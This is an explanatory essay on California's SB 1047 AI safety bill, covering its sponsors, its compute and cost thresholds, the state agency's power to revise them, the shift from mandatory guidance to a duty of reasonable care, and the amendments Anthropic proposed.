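# Scott Wiener and the SB 1047 sponsors on adjustable AI thresholds

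## The bill, its sponsors and the worry about fixed standards, 2023 to May 2024

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have required any company training a very large model to test the model for dangerous capabilities, write a plan for keeping it safe, and be able to shut it off.

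Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about timing. Developers were still working out how to test models for danger, and the models changed greatly from year to year. Critics said that a statute written in 2024 would fix in law a computing threshold and a set of practices that would soon look wrong. Wiener eventually answered that the parts most likely to become outdated could change without a new law, because a state agency would revise the threshold and developers' duties would follow guidance updated as the field changed. The bill did not give the agency that power until June 2024. Early drafts instead addressed the threshold's aging with a clause about how well a model performed.

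### What developers would have had to do

The bill began from a short list of disasters. In the text as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to bring about any of these harms, and if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

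- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more;
- damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill called these "critical harms". Later amendments changed the wording (cyberattacks and autonomous crime could also qualify by causing mass casualties, not only $500 million in damage), but the final text kept the same four categories. The bill did not cover deepfakes or biased decisions, the subjects of many other AI bills.

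The bill required a developer to assess, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later changes to the model. A developer that could make this determination was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

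A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The developer had to run those tests after training. Before release it had to put reasonable safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release it had to submit yearly certifications to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the early versions would have created, and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

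Under the bill, developers would assess their own models without needing a licence or waiting for any agency's approval, as the campaign for the bill stressed in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer on its website. In April Wiener made the safety determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption", and in June an Assembly committee removed it. The protocol, testing, safeguards and shutdown capability stayed in the bill to the end.

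### The sponsors and the road to the Senate vote

In September 2023, five months before the bill, Wiener introduced an outline as SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do and draws comment before anyone writes the full text. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a framework in which the computing power used to develop a model would trigger the requirements. Developers would disclose which risks they were testing for, how they planned to improve the tests over time, and what they would do if warning signs appeared. Wiener wanted to act while testing was still unfinished work because, in his view, society had allowed social media to spread without first evaluating the risks.

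In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs it, often helping to draft it and to find witnesses and votes. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice was a youth-led AI policy group. Economic Security California Action is the California arm of the national group Economic Security Project Action. Its background in economic policy helps explain why the bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

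The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–0 on April 2, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The bill went through five rounds of amendments between March 20 and May 16. On May 20, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener told developers and researchers that more than three months remained for feedback and amendments. The full Senate passed the bill 32–1 the next day.

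That margin is a poor measure of industry opinion. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill from early on, as did the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it.

### Why a law would count operations

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust its internal numbers, or weights. Each operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total measures how much computation was used to train the model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure for its reporting rules.

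No model had reached that threshold when the Senate voted, and the bill was aimed at the next generation of models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the analysis for the April hearing, includes a statement from Wiener explaining why the bill's threshold was based on computation. He said that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests suggested that they were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs.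 He argued that nobody could rule out a hazardous capability in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without testing for one. Computation also has a practical advantage that Wiener did not mention in the statement, which is that a developer can calculate it before training begins but can measure capabilities only once the model exists.

Wiener conceded in the same statement that performance on any individual task is less predictable than the average. But the bill was concerned with individual tasks, such as help with making a biological weapon, so it would rely on the relation between computation and capability where that relation is weakest. The proxy is still partly defensible, because crossing 10^26 only obliged the developer to check whether the model was dangerous. A rough filter is tolerable for that purpose if checking costs little compared with the training run.

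It does not address dangerous models below the threshold, though. The Chamber of Commerce coalition told the Judiciary Committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, since a small model could pose much greater risks than a large one. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, was more sympathetic to the drafters. It called the threshold one of two ways to target the bill and said it is hard to write requirements that apply only to models capable of massive harm.

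### Two ways for a rule to harden

Ossification means that early rules stay in force after the technology or the evidence has changed. The word describes what the critics feared, though Wiener himself used other terms. The worry took two forms, and each needs a different remedy.

One problem with a fixed threshold is that it can go out of date. The coalition predicted that thresholds like 10^26 would "become obsolete within a year, requiring the law to change yet again". If developers learn to get more out of each operation, dangerous models may appear well below 10^26 and the law will miss them. The law will also burden developers and regulators needlessly if models above 10^26 turn out to be harmless and common.

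The other form of the worry concerns the bill's duties, and adjusting a number would not resolve it. SB 1047 required developers to name tests that would rule out a hazardous capability, before anyone had settled what such tests should be. It also required them to follow "covered guidance", which included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal measurement agency) and the Frontier Model Division, industry best practices, and the work of standards bodies. The coalition objected that no one knew what would qualify as a best practice. It wanted California to wait for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, to finish its work before considering safety protocols. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had made a similar case for federal leadership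 less than two weeks after the bill appeared.

The coalition also saw a catch-22 because the bill called for a safety determination before training, but a developer learns what a model can do by training it. The Judiciary Committee's reading of the text was better. The bill asked developers to decide whether they could make the determination, and the committee expected that most could not. Those developers would then train under the required protections and test afterwards. Still, the committee's answer does not provide the tests they would need.

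Wiener responded in April that he had left the definition of covered guidance open on purpose. He said it was too early to specify all the right guidelines, or even which organizations would write them, because the field would be adapting. This addresses the fear that duties would become fixed, since a law that refers to current practice changes when the practice does. But the committee found the language "arguably overly vague", and the more freely requirements can change, the less a developer facing penalties knows in advance about what the law requires. Some of the coalition's complaints were about this uncertainty more than rigidity. Wiener promised to keep looking for a balance.

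### The first definitions of "covered model"

A "covered model" is simply a model to which the law applies. The definition changed in substance between February and June.

| Text | Computation | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | *Or* similar expected performance on common benchmarks |
| April 16 | More than 10^26 operations | *Or* enough computation to expect performance at least equal to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 |
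| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations | *And* a computing cost above $100 million |

Read literally, the phrase "in 2024" in the February wording limited the computation test to that year, so a run of the same size in 2025 would be covered only through the performance test. A separate line covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, presumably so that a single weak score would not exempt a developer. During the spring Wiener agreed to strike "in 2024" from the computation test, where the Judiciary Committee treated it as a drafting leftover. The year stayed in the performance clause, where it set 2024 models as the standard for comparison.

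In the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that clause fixed the standard of performance and let the amount of computation vary. Suppose, using an invented rate, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every year. A model trained in 2026 with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the bill's stated threshold of 10^26, would then match a 2024 model trained at that threshold. The law would cover the newer model without a new regulation or an amendment to the statute. The Judiciary Committee said the clause was meant to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harm covered as the right metrics changed.

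The clause was clever but awkward in places. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used", which the text did not specify. If the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, a developer also had to compare its planned model with a 10^26 model that perhaps nobody had built. The clause could only add models to the bill's coverage, so even if 10^26 had proved harmless, every model above it would have stayed covered.

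However, the clause failed because it succeeded at tracking progress. As methods improve, smaller and smaller companies can match the performance of a 2024 frontier model, and the clause would have covered their models too. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an account from a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that critics feared this spread to smaller models. People who think the capability is the danger should want the law to spread that way, because a model that can help to build a weapon is no safer for being cheap to make, but people who worry about burdens on startups should not. Wiener sided with the startups, saying that the requirements should fall on "well-resourced developers".

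The performance clause was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on May 21. The California Legislature struck it out in the amendments of June 5 and instead required that the computation cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, with that threshold adjusted for inflation from 2026.

At first this cost floor would have excluded very little, since the campaign's explainer estimated that any model past 10^26 would cost over $100 million to train. Over time it would have narrowed the law's coverage, whereas the clause it replaced would have widened it. If the price of computation halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and drop out of the law, even with the same number of operations and the same capabilities. According to MultiState, supporters of AI regulation complained that the change weakened the bill's longevity. They were right that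 it did, because the June 5 text had lost the only part of the definition that kept pace with better training methods, and 10^26 would stay fixed until somebody gained the power to change it.

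## The power to revise the computing threshold, June to August 2024

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains startups, sent California lawmakers an open letter against SB 1047. About 140 AI startups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Among other complaints, they called the 10^26 threshold "problematic", as ITPro reported in *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They argued that AI was still evolving, so any specific metric could quickly become arbitrary as new models came out.

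Wiener (2024) replied on July 1 with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He addressed the letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that was also campaigning against the bill. Much of it is combative, with section after section headed "False claim". He was milder about the threshold, writing that he could understand the concern and appreciated Y Combinator raising it.

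Wiener answered that the 10^26 computing threshold excluded models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, and that the $100 million cost floor limited the bill to the largest models. He added that recent amendments would let the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator, change the 10^26 figure "after 2027", taking into account the latest science and input from academics, industry and open-source developers. He wrote that a more flexible threshold would allow the bill "to adapt as we learn more about AI safety and risk."

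### Reasons to move the number down, or up

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added the power to change the computing threshold less than two weeks before Wiener wrote. It explained its reasoning in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on June 18.

The committee thought a threshold of 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. It considered it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of the day, could cause a critical harm. But training data were becoming more useful and model designs more careful, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. The European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless. In five years there might be models a thousand times larger, and rigorously testing every 10^26 model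 would then make little sense and could overwhelm the regulator.

The committee was more worried about another threshold in the bill, which covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became responsible for it. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for what other people had done to its model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that training data.

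Nobody in 2024 knew where either line belonged, so the committee wanted a regulator to redraw both as evidence came in.

### What section 11547.6 required

The final bill, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, kept a changed version of the power in section 11547.6 and assigned it to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The agency had to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, to update the computing thresholds for initial training and for fine-tuning. Wiener's "after 2027" was therefore imprecise, because the bill fixed the 10^26 threshold only until January 1, 2027, and a new one could apply from that day.

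The agency's updated definition had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. It also had to apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The July text had said "greatest risk", a relative test that some models would always meet, even if all of them were safe. Under the "significant risk" wording, the agency had to judge how dangerous the models were, and it could have concluded that models of a given size no longer met the test.

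In writing the regulations the agency had to take three things into account:

- how much computing power had gone into covered models that had proved reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The item about computing power directs the agency to covered models, but the case for lowering a threshold would come from a dangerous model below it, which is by definition not covered. The agency could still have considered such a model under scientific literature or technological developments, but the bill did not direct it to look for one. The section also does not specify who was to identify the dangerous models.

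The Board of Frontier Models would then have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency had adopted nothing by January 1, 2027, the old definition, with its 10^26 threshold, would have stayed in force until it did. This default would have kept the law from lapsing if the agency was late, but inaction would also have preserved the 2024 threshold indefinitely.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's August 2 reply to Wiener, argued that the bill imposed "no requirements or guardrails" on changes to the thresholds and gave the Division far too much unchecked discretion. This is wrong as stated, because the July text the firm was criticizing already had the required inputs and most of the criteria. The Assembly committee had called the same discretion "considerably constrained", which is too generous. Criteria like "technological developments" would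 let a regulator defend a wide range of thresholds. The regulator would have to give reasons, which a court could examine, but a startup could not tell from the criteria where the threshold would be set.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about fine-tuning. In the July text, the $100 million minimum protected only people who trained a model from scratch. Fine-tuning had no minimum cost, so the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until it applied to small companies adapting somebody else's covered model. The firm then overstated its case by noting that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. Those models were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the fine-tuning threshold did not apply to them.

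### A new regulator and a larger Board

Wiener's amendments of August 15 abolished the Frontier Model Division before it existed. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed this to critics who feared excessive institutional overhead. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He described updating the compute threshold as one of the Division's three most important responsibilities, which moved to the Government Operations Agency along with safety guidance and rules for auditors. The main differences between the California Legislature's text of July 3 and the final one are these:

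| | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who updates the thresholds | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Role of the Board | Supervises the Division | Approves regulations before they take effect |
| Members of the Board | Five | Nine |
| Cost floor for fine-tuning | None | $10 million |
| Who receives compliance statements and incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

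Developers owed the Division yearly certifications and incident reports, which would have been some of the best evidence for moving a threshold. After August, these went to the Attorney General, while a different agency set the threshold. Nothing in section 11547.6 required the Attorney General to pass them on to that agency. The Division could also have charged developers fees to cover its costs, a power that the section did not give the agency.

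The Governor would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. One would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The other three would have been experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background. The weapons, safety and cybersecurity seats were new in August and gave the Board people who could judge whether a model was dangerous. The earlier five-member version had reserved seats only for open source, industry and academia.

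The final text also had conflict-of-interest rules, which the July text lacked. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a job incompatible with their duties. They could not have a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated, when they joined or during their term. Read strictly, the financial-interest rule would bar employees and shareholders of the largest developers from the industry seat, leaving it to somebody from a company the law did not cover.

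These rules addressed the fear that companies would capture the Board, but did less to limit political control. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever had appointed them could dismiss them at any time, so a governor could have removed five of the nine. The Governor also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency, and so would have had influence over both the agency that proposed a new threshold and a majority of the Board that approved it.

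### What the cost floor left to revise

The Assembly committee had pointed out in June that the agency could change the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost floor. The committee noted that if the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm, the legislature might have to change the cost floor.

An example with illustrative figures, not market prices, shows how much this limited the power. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours.

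| Price of one chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

At $2 an hour, the agency could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^25 and bring in the models between the two. Lowering it further would have no effect, because a smaller run costs less than $100 million and the law does not cover it.

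At $1 an hour, lowering the 10^26 threshold adds no models, because the smallest run that costs $100 million already uses 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The agency can still raise the threshold, and each increase beyond 1.4 × 10^26 can remove models from the law. As computation gets cheaper, then, the agency loses the ability to cover more models by revising the threshold but can still exempt them.

The committee's own case for a lower threshold has the same problem. Its example was a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, such a model would cost about $14 million to train, and the law would cover it only if the price were above $14 an hour. Unless real prices were several times higher than the illustrative ones, the agency could not have brought that model under the law even on the first day it had the power to revise the threshold.

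The agency had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. The August amendments set a minimum cost of $10 million, which at $2 an hour buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold's starting value. Lowering the threshold below that would have had no effect. But the committee was concerned about fine-tunes that cost almost nothing, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for those whatever the agency did.

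Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill writing as thezvi, was very confident in *Guide to SB 1047* that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and presumed that 3 × 10^25 would cost less than $10 million. He concluded that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This did not trouble him much. He opened the guide by assuring readers that the law did not affect anyone who spent less than those sums, and that only another law could change this.

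Others on the same side presented the fixed dollar amounts as a strength. The Assembly committee cited the $100 million floor to argue that the bill's requirements were not onerous. Calvin promised that no government agency could change the fine-tuning floor, so smaller fine-tuning runs would "never produce obligations under the bill". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, makes this point about the monetary thresholds twice.

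The bill offered a flexible threshold to people who feared the number would become outdated. It also assured startups worried about a lower threshold that the law would never cover cheap models without a new vote of the legislature. Both offers were genuine, but they would conflict if cheap models became dangerous, because a law that adapted to the evidence would have to cover them. In that case, the bill favored the assurance to startups. That may have been necessary to pass it, but it made Wiener's claim that the threshold could adapt much stronger for upward revisions than for downward ones.

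Opponents had another objection to the floor. In *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, Chilson, Stout, Nelson and colleagues (2024) pointed out that because computing costs fall quickly, a competitor could train a model six months after a covered one and face no regulation. Writing for free-market think tanks and advocacy groups, they called this result "nonsensical". The illustrative prices support their point, since the law covers a 10^26 run at $2 an hour and misses the same run at $1. Their claim that the law would regulate the earlier developer "in perpetuity" goes too far, because the agency could have released that developer by raising the threshold. But the agency could not have extended the law to the competitor, which is the half of the problem that matters for safety.

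The yearly adjustment for inflation would have widened the gap, because the dollar floor would have risen with consumer prices while the price of computation was likely to fall. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, observed in its letter *SB 1047* (2024) that inflation and improvements in computing "will not move together".

Engine mainly argued that revising the threshold would only expose how arbitrary it was. Regulators might raise it to keep up with frontier models, or they might lower it if they decided that developers could now do more with less computing power. Engine preferred rules on harmful outputs and high-risk uses, which it thought would remain suitable for longer. But a threshold that changes with the evidence is less arbitrary than a fixed one. The objection is stronger as a complaint about planning, because a company deciding in 2026 whether to start a large training run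 could not have known whether the agency would raise or lower the threshold.

There was also some doubt about how to measure the cost, which the bill based on average market prices for cloud computing. In R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups objected that big customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, so an average would be "difficult to impossible" to determine. They mistakenly blamed this on the agency's discretion, when the bill left the estimate to the developer's reasonable assessment. Still, each developer would calculate for itself the condition most likely to decide whether the law applied, and the agency had no power to replace that condition with a firmer one.

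### Whether a yearly rule could keep up

Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, training runs would have quadrupled between annual revisions and grown more than twentyfold between the bill's passage and January 2027, before the agency could change anything. The firm compared the thresholds with the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. The comparison is a good argument against a fixed threshold but a weaker one against a threshold that an agency has to review every year and could set with the coming year's growth in mind.

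It is unclear whether the agency would have met its deadlines. To adopt a regulation in California, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes written comments for at least 45 days, answers them, and submits the result to the Office of Administrative Law for review. Section 11547.6 did not exempt the agency from this procedure and also required the Board's approval. To complete all of these steps every year, the agency would have had to start each revision soon after finishing the previous one.

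California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 and gave it until July 1, 2022, to adopt its main regulations. It completed the first set in March 2023, almost nine months late. Unlike the privacy agency, which was new and had many rules to write, the Government Operations Agency already existed and had two numbers to update. But it would have been new to AI, and the same section required it to issue auditing regulations and safety guidance by the same day. Once a rule is in place, revising it can take so much work that an agency leaves it unchanged, a problem administrative lawyers have called "ossification" since the early 1990s.

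The harm from a late revision would have depended on its direction. If the agency was slow to raise the threshold, developers of harmless models would have kept writing safety protocols and paying for audits they did not need. A delay in lowering it might have let a dangerous model escape the law, but once computation was cheap enough, that model would have fallen below the cost floor and escaped however quickly the agency worked.

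## Duties tied to evolving guidance, August 2024

On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener and urged the legislature to put SB 1047 aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The startups had complained that the bill's numerical threshold would go out of date, but Lofgren objected that the bill required firms to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". Developers also had no standardized tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm.

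Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, but pointed to a detailed draft it had published in July on managing the misuse of powerful models. He also cited the safety commitments that the largest developers had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that because the bill referred to NIST's standards and to industry practice, its framework could "robustly evolve over time rather than become outdated." He also argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

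Wiener was right that some guidance existed, but a draft list of good practices cannot reliably detect whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and he did not answer Lofgren's point about tests. His "never" was also too strong, because she had asked for more study, not complete standards. Still, standards for a technology that changes every year will always be partly provisional, so any legislature that regulates it will have to rely on unfinished standards.

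Senator Wiener's argument had also changed since February, when his office announced the bill and promised to carry forward the work of a new NIST consortium by "helping codify those best practices in statute". Writing current best practices into law is close to what the critics feared. By August, the bill referred to best practices without codifying them.

### From "implement" to "consider"

Lofgren's description matched the spring versions of the bill, which required developers to "implement all covered guidance" and required their safety protocols to meet any further criteria that the Frontier Model Division stated in guidance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed both requirements in June, seven weeks before Lofgren's objection, and wrote instead that developers "shall consider applicable guidance". Wiener accepted "the removal of covered guidance" at the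 hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript.

Later that month, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats wrote to Governor Newsom. Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill would not make NIST's guidance a requirement. Wiener had not told Lofgren this.

The final text is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Its central requirement was a general duty for developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In meeting their obligations, developers had to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, NIST, the Government Operations Agency and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". The Government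 Operations Agency had to issue its own guidance every year.

Each developer wrote its own safety and security protocol, including the testing procedure, and had to review it every year in light of the model's capabilities and industry practice. If the Attorney General sued, a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would look at:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
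- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". That matters most for the comparison with other developers, because an entire industry can be careless, as American courts have long recognized. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Under SB 1047, a court could likewise have found that every leading developer's testing fell short.

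### A developer with an outdated test

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and a developer tested whether its models could help someone make biological weapons by asking them written questions about virology. Suppose researchers then showed that a model with a poor score could still guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, and NIST responded by recommending supervised trials with novices.

The developer would have had to consider the new method, but the recommendation would not have been binding. The developer's next annual review would also have had to account for any change in industry practice. The developer could then have adopted the trials, or kept the written questions and been ready to explain why. If it materially changed the protocol, it would have had 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General.

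Before releasing its next model, the developer had to assess whether that model could cause a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. For the older model, still on the market, it had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. An officer who knew that the main test had been discredited would have been uncomfortable signing it.

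Keeping the written questions might have been lawful, but it was risky. If the model later helped somebody cause mass casualties, the developer's protocol would be compared with its rivals' in court. It would look inferior if most rivals had switched to trials and comparable if none had. In the second case, NIST's recommendation would be among the strongest evidence against the developer.

The duty could change in this way without action by the legislature or the state agency, so this part of Wiener's answer did not depend on anyone meeting a rulemaking deadline.

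### The August 15 amendments and Anthropic

The duty of reasonable care was itself new. Until August 15, a protocol had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. That is hard to promise without good tests, because it depends on how sure the developer can be of the result. Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, which can be sensible even when the available tests are poor. Calvin explained the change in similar terms, writing that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil liability for injuries.

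Earlier texts required developers to name specific tests before training began. Calvin wrote that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to specify its tests in advance, so the same amendments changed the final bill to require a testing procedure before training and a record of the actual tests before release. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

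Several of these changes followed proposals from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, which would have had to comply with the law. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. The company drew on experience with its own safety policy, then less than a year old. Senior staff had spent months drafting the policy, yet they still found many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic described such policies as "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. It also said it was impractical to describe every test before a training run that might last months.

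Anthropic wanted developers to publish a protocol whose content the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. If a catastrophe followed, the protocol's quality would be a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also proposed abolishing the Frontier Model Division and letting the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold, but did not mention lowering it. The legislature agreed to judge care partly by the protocol and abolished the Division. It kept the duty to consider state guidance, which Anthropic had criticized as "yet-to-be-written", and allowed the threshold to be raised or lowered.

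On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original. It thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs, but was not certain. It argued that the best answer to a fast-moving field was "very adaptable regulation", which could require a safety process without prescribing its contents. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. It also saw an argument for acting early that Lofgren had missed: if nobody yet knows how to test these models well, a law that makes developers answer for the quality of their testing gives them a reason to learn how.

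When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's successor bill a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the 2024 effort. The phrase fits the July text but poorly describes the final bill, whose protocols Anthropic itself had called flexible.

Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that some supporters of regulation saw the August move to reasonable care and the narrower enforcement before any harm occurred as a watered-down compromise. The complaint about reasonable care is weaker than it looks, because the final text still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful they had been.

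The second is stronger. If a training run cost $100 million, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, while $500 million of damage could qualify as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or a court order before any harm occurred. But if nobody sought such an order, a court might not have ruled on a developer's testing until after a disaster.

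### Binding rules for auditors

The agency's guidance to developers was advisory, but its regulations for auditors were binding, and an auditor who broke them intentionally or recklessly could face civil penalties. Before August, the bill would only have had the Frontier Model Division issue optional guidance to auditors. The bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026.

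Audits could have given the agency's advice more force. Auditors had to assess compliance with all of the developer's duties, including reasonable care, for which there was no checklist. The agency's guidance could contain "more specific components of, or requirements under" those same duties, so an auditor worried about penalties would probably have used it as one. Developers could refuse an auditor's recommendations, but they had to publish a redacted report and let the Attorney General see the rest.

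Anthropic noted this interplay in its August letter. As best it understood, the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it worried that the wording was ambiguous. It warned that audits might lose their focus on the core safety questions if the agency did the job badly.

Andreessen Horowitz had already described a second route in its letter of August 2, where it observed that courts and regulators often treat state-approved guidelines as signs of what is reasonable, even when those guidelines lack the force of law. The firm was writing about proposed guidelines for open-source models, but the observation applies equally to the agency's guidance. The agency had to issue guidance every year, so the observation does not show that guidance would have become fixed. But if the agency had fallen behind, auditors and courts might have kept applying its old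 advice, and a cautious developer would have followed that advice instead of a better method of its own.

The comparison between developers could have had a similar effect. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Democratic congresswoman from the Bay Area, credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They still opposed the bill, partly because they feared that the few firms it covered could influence the regulatory process to protect their own power. Under the final text, those firms would not have needed to lobby to do this, because a court would have judged a competitor partly by the firms' own protocols.

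### Vague duties and expanding regulators

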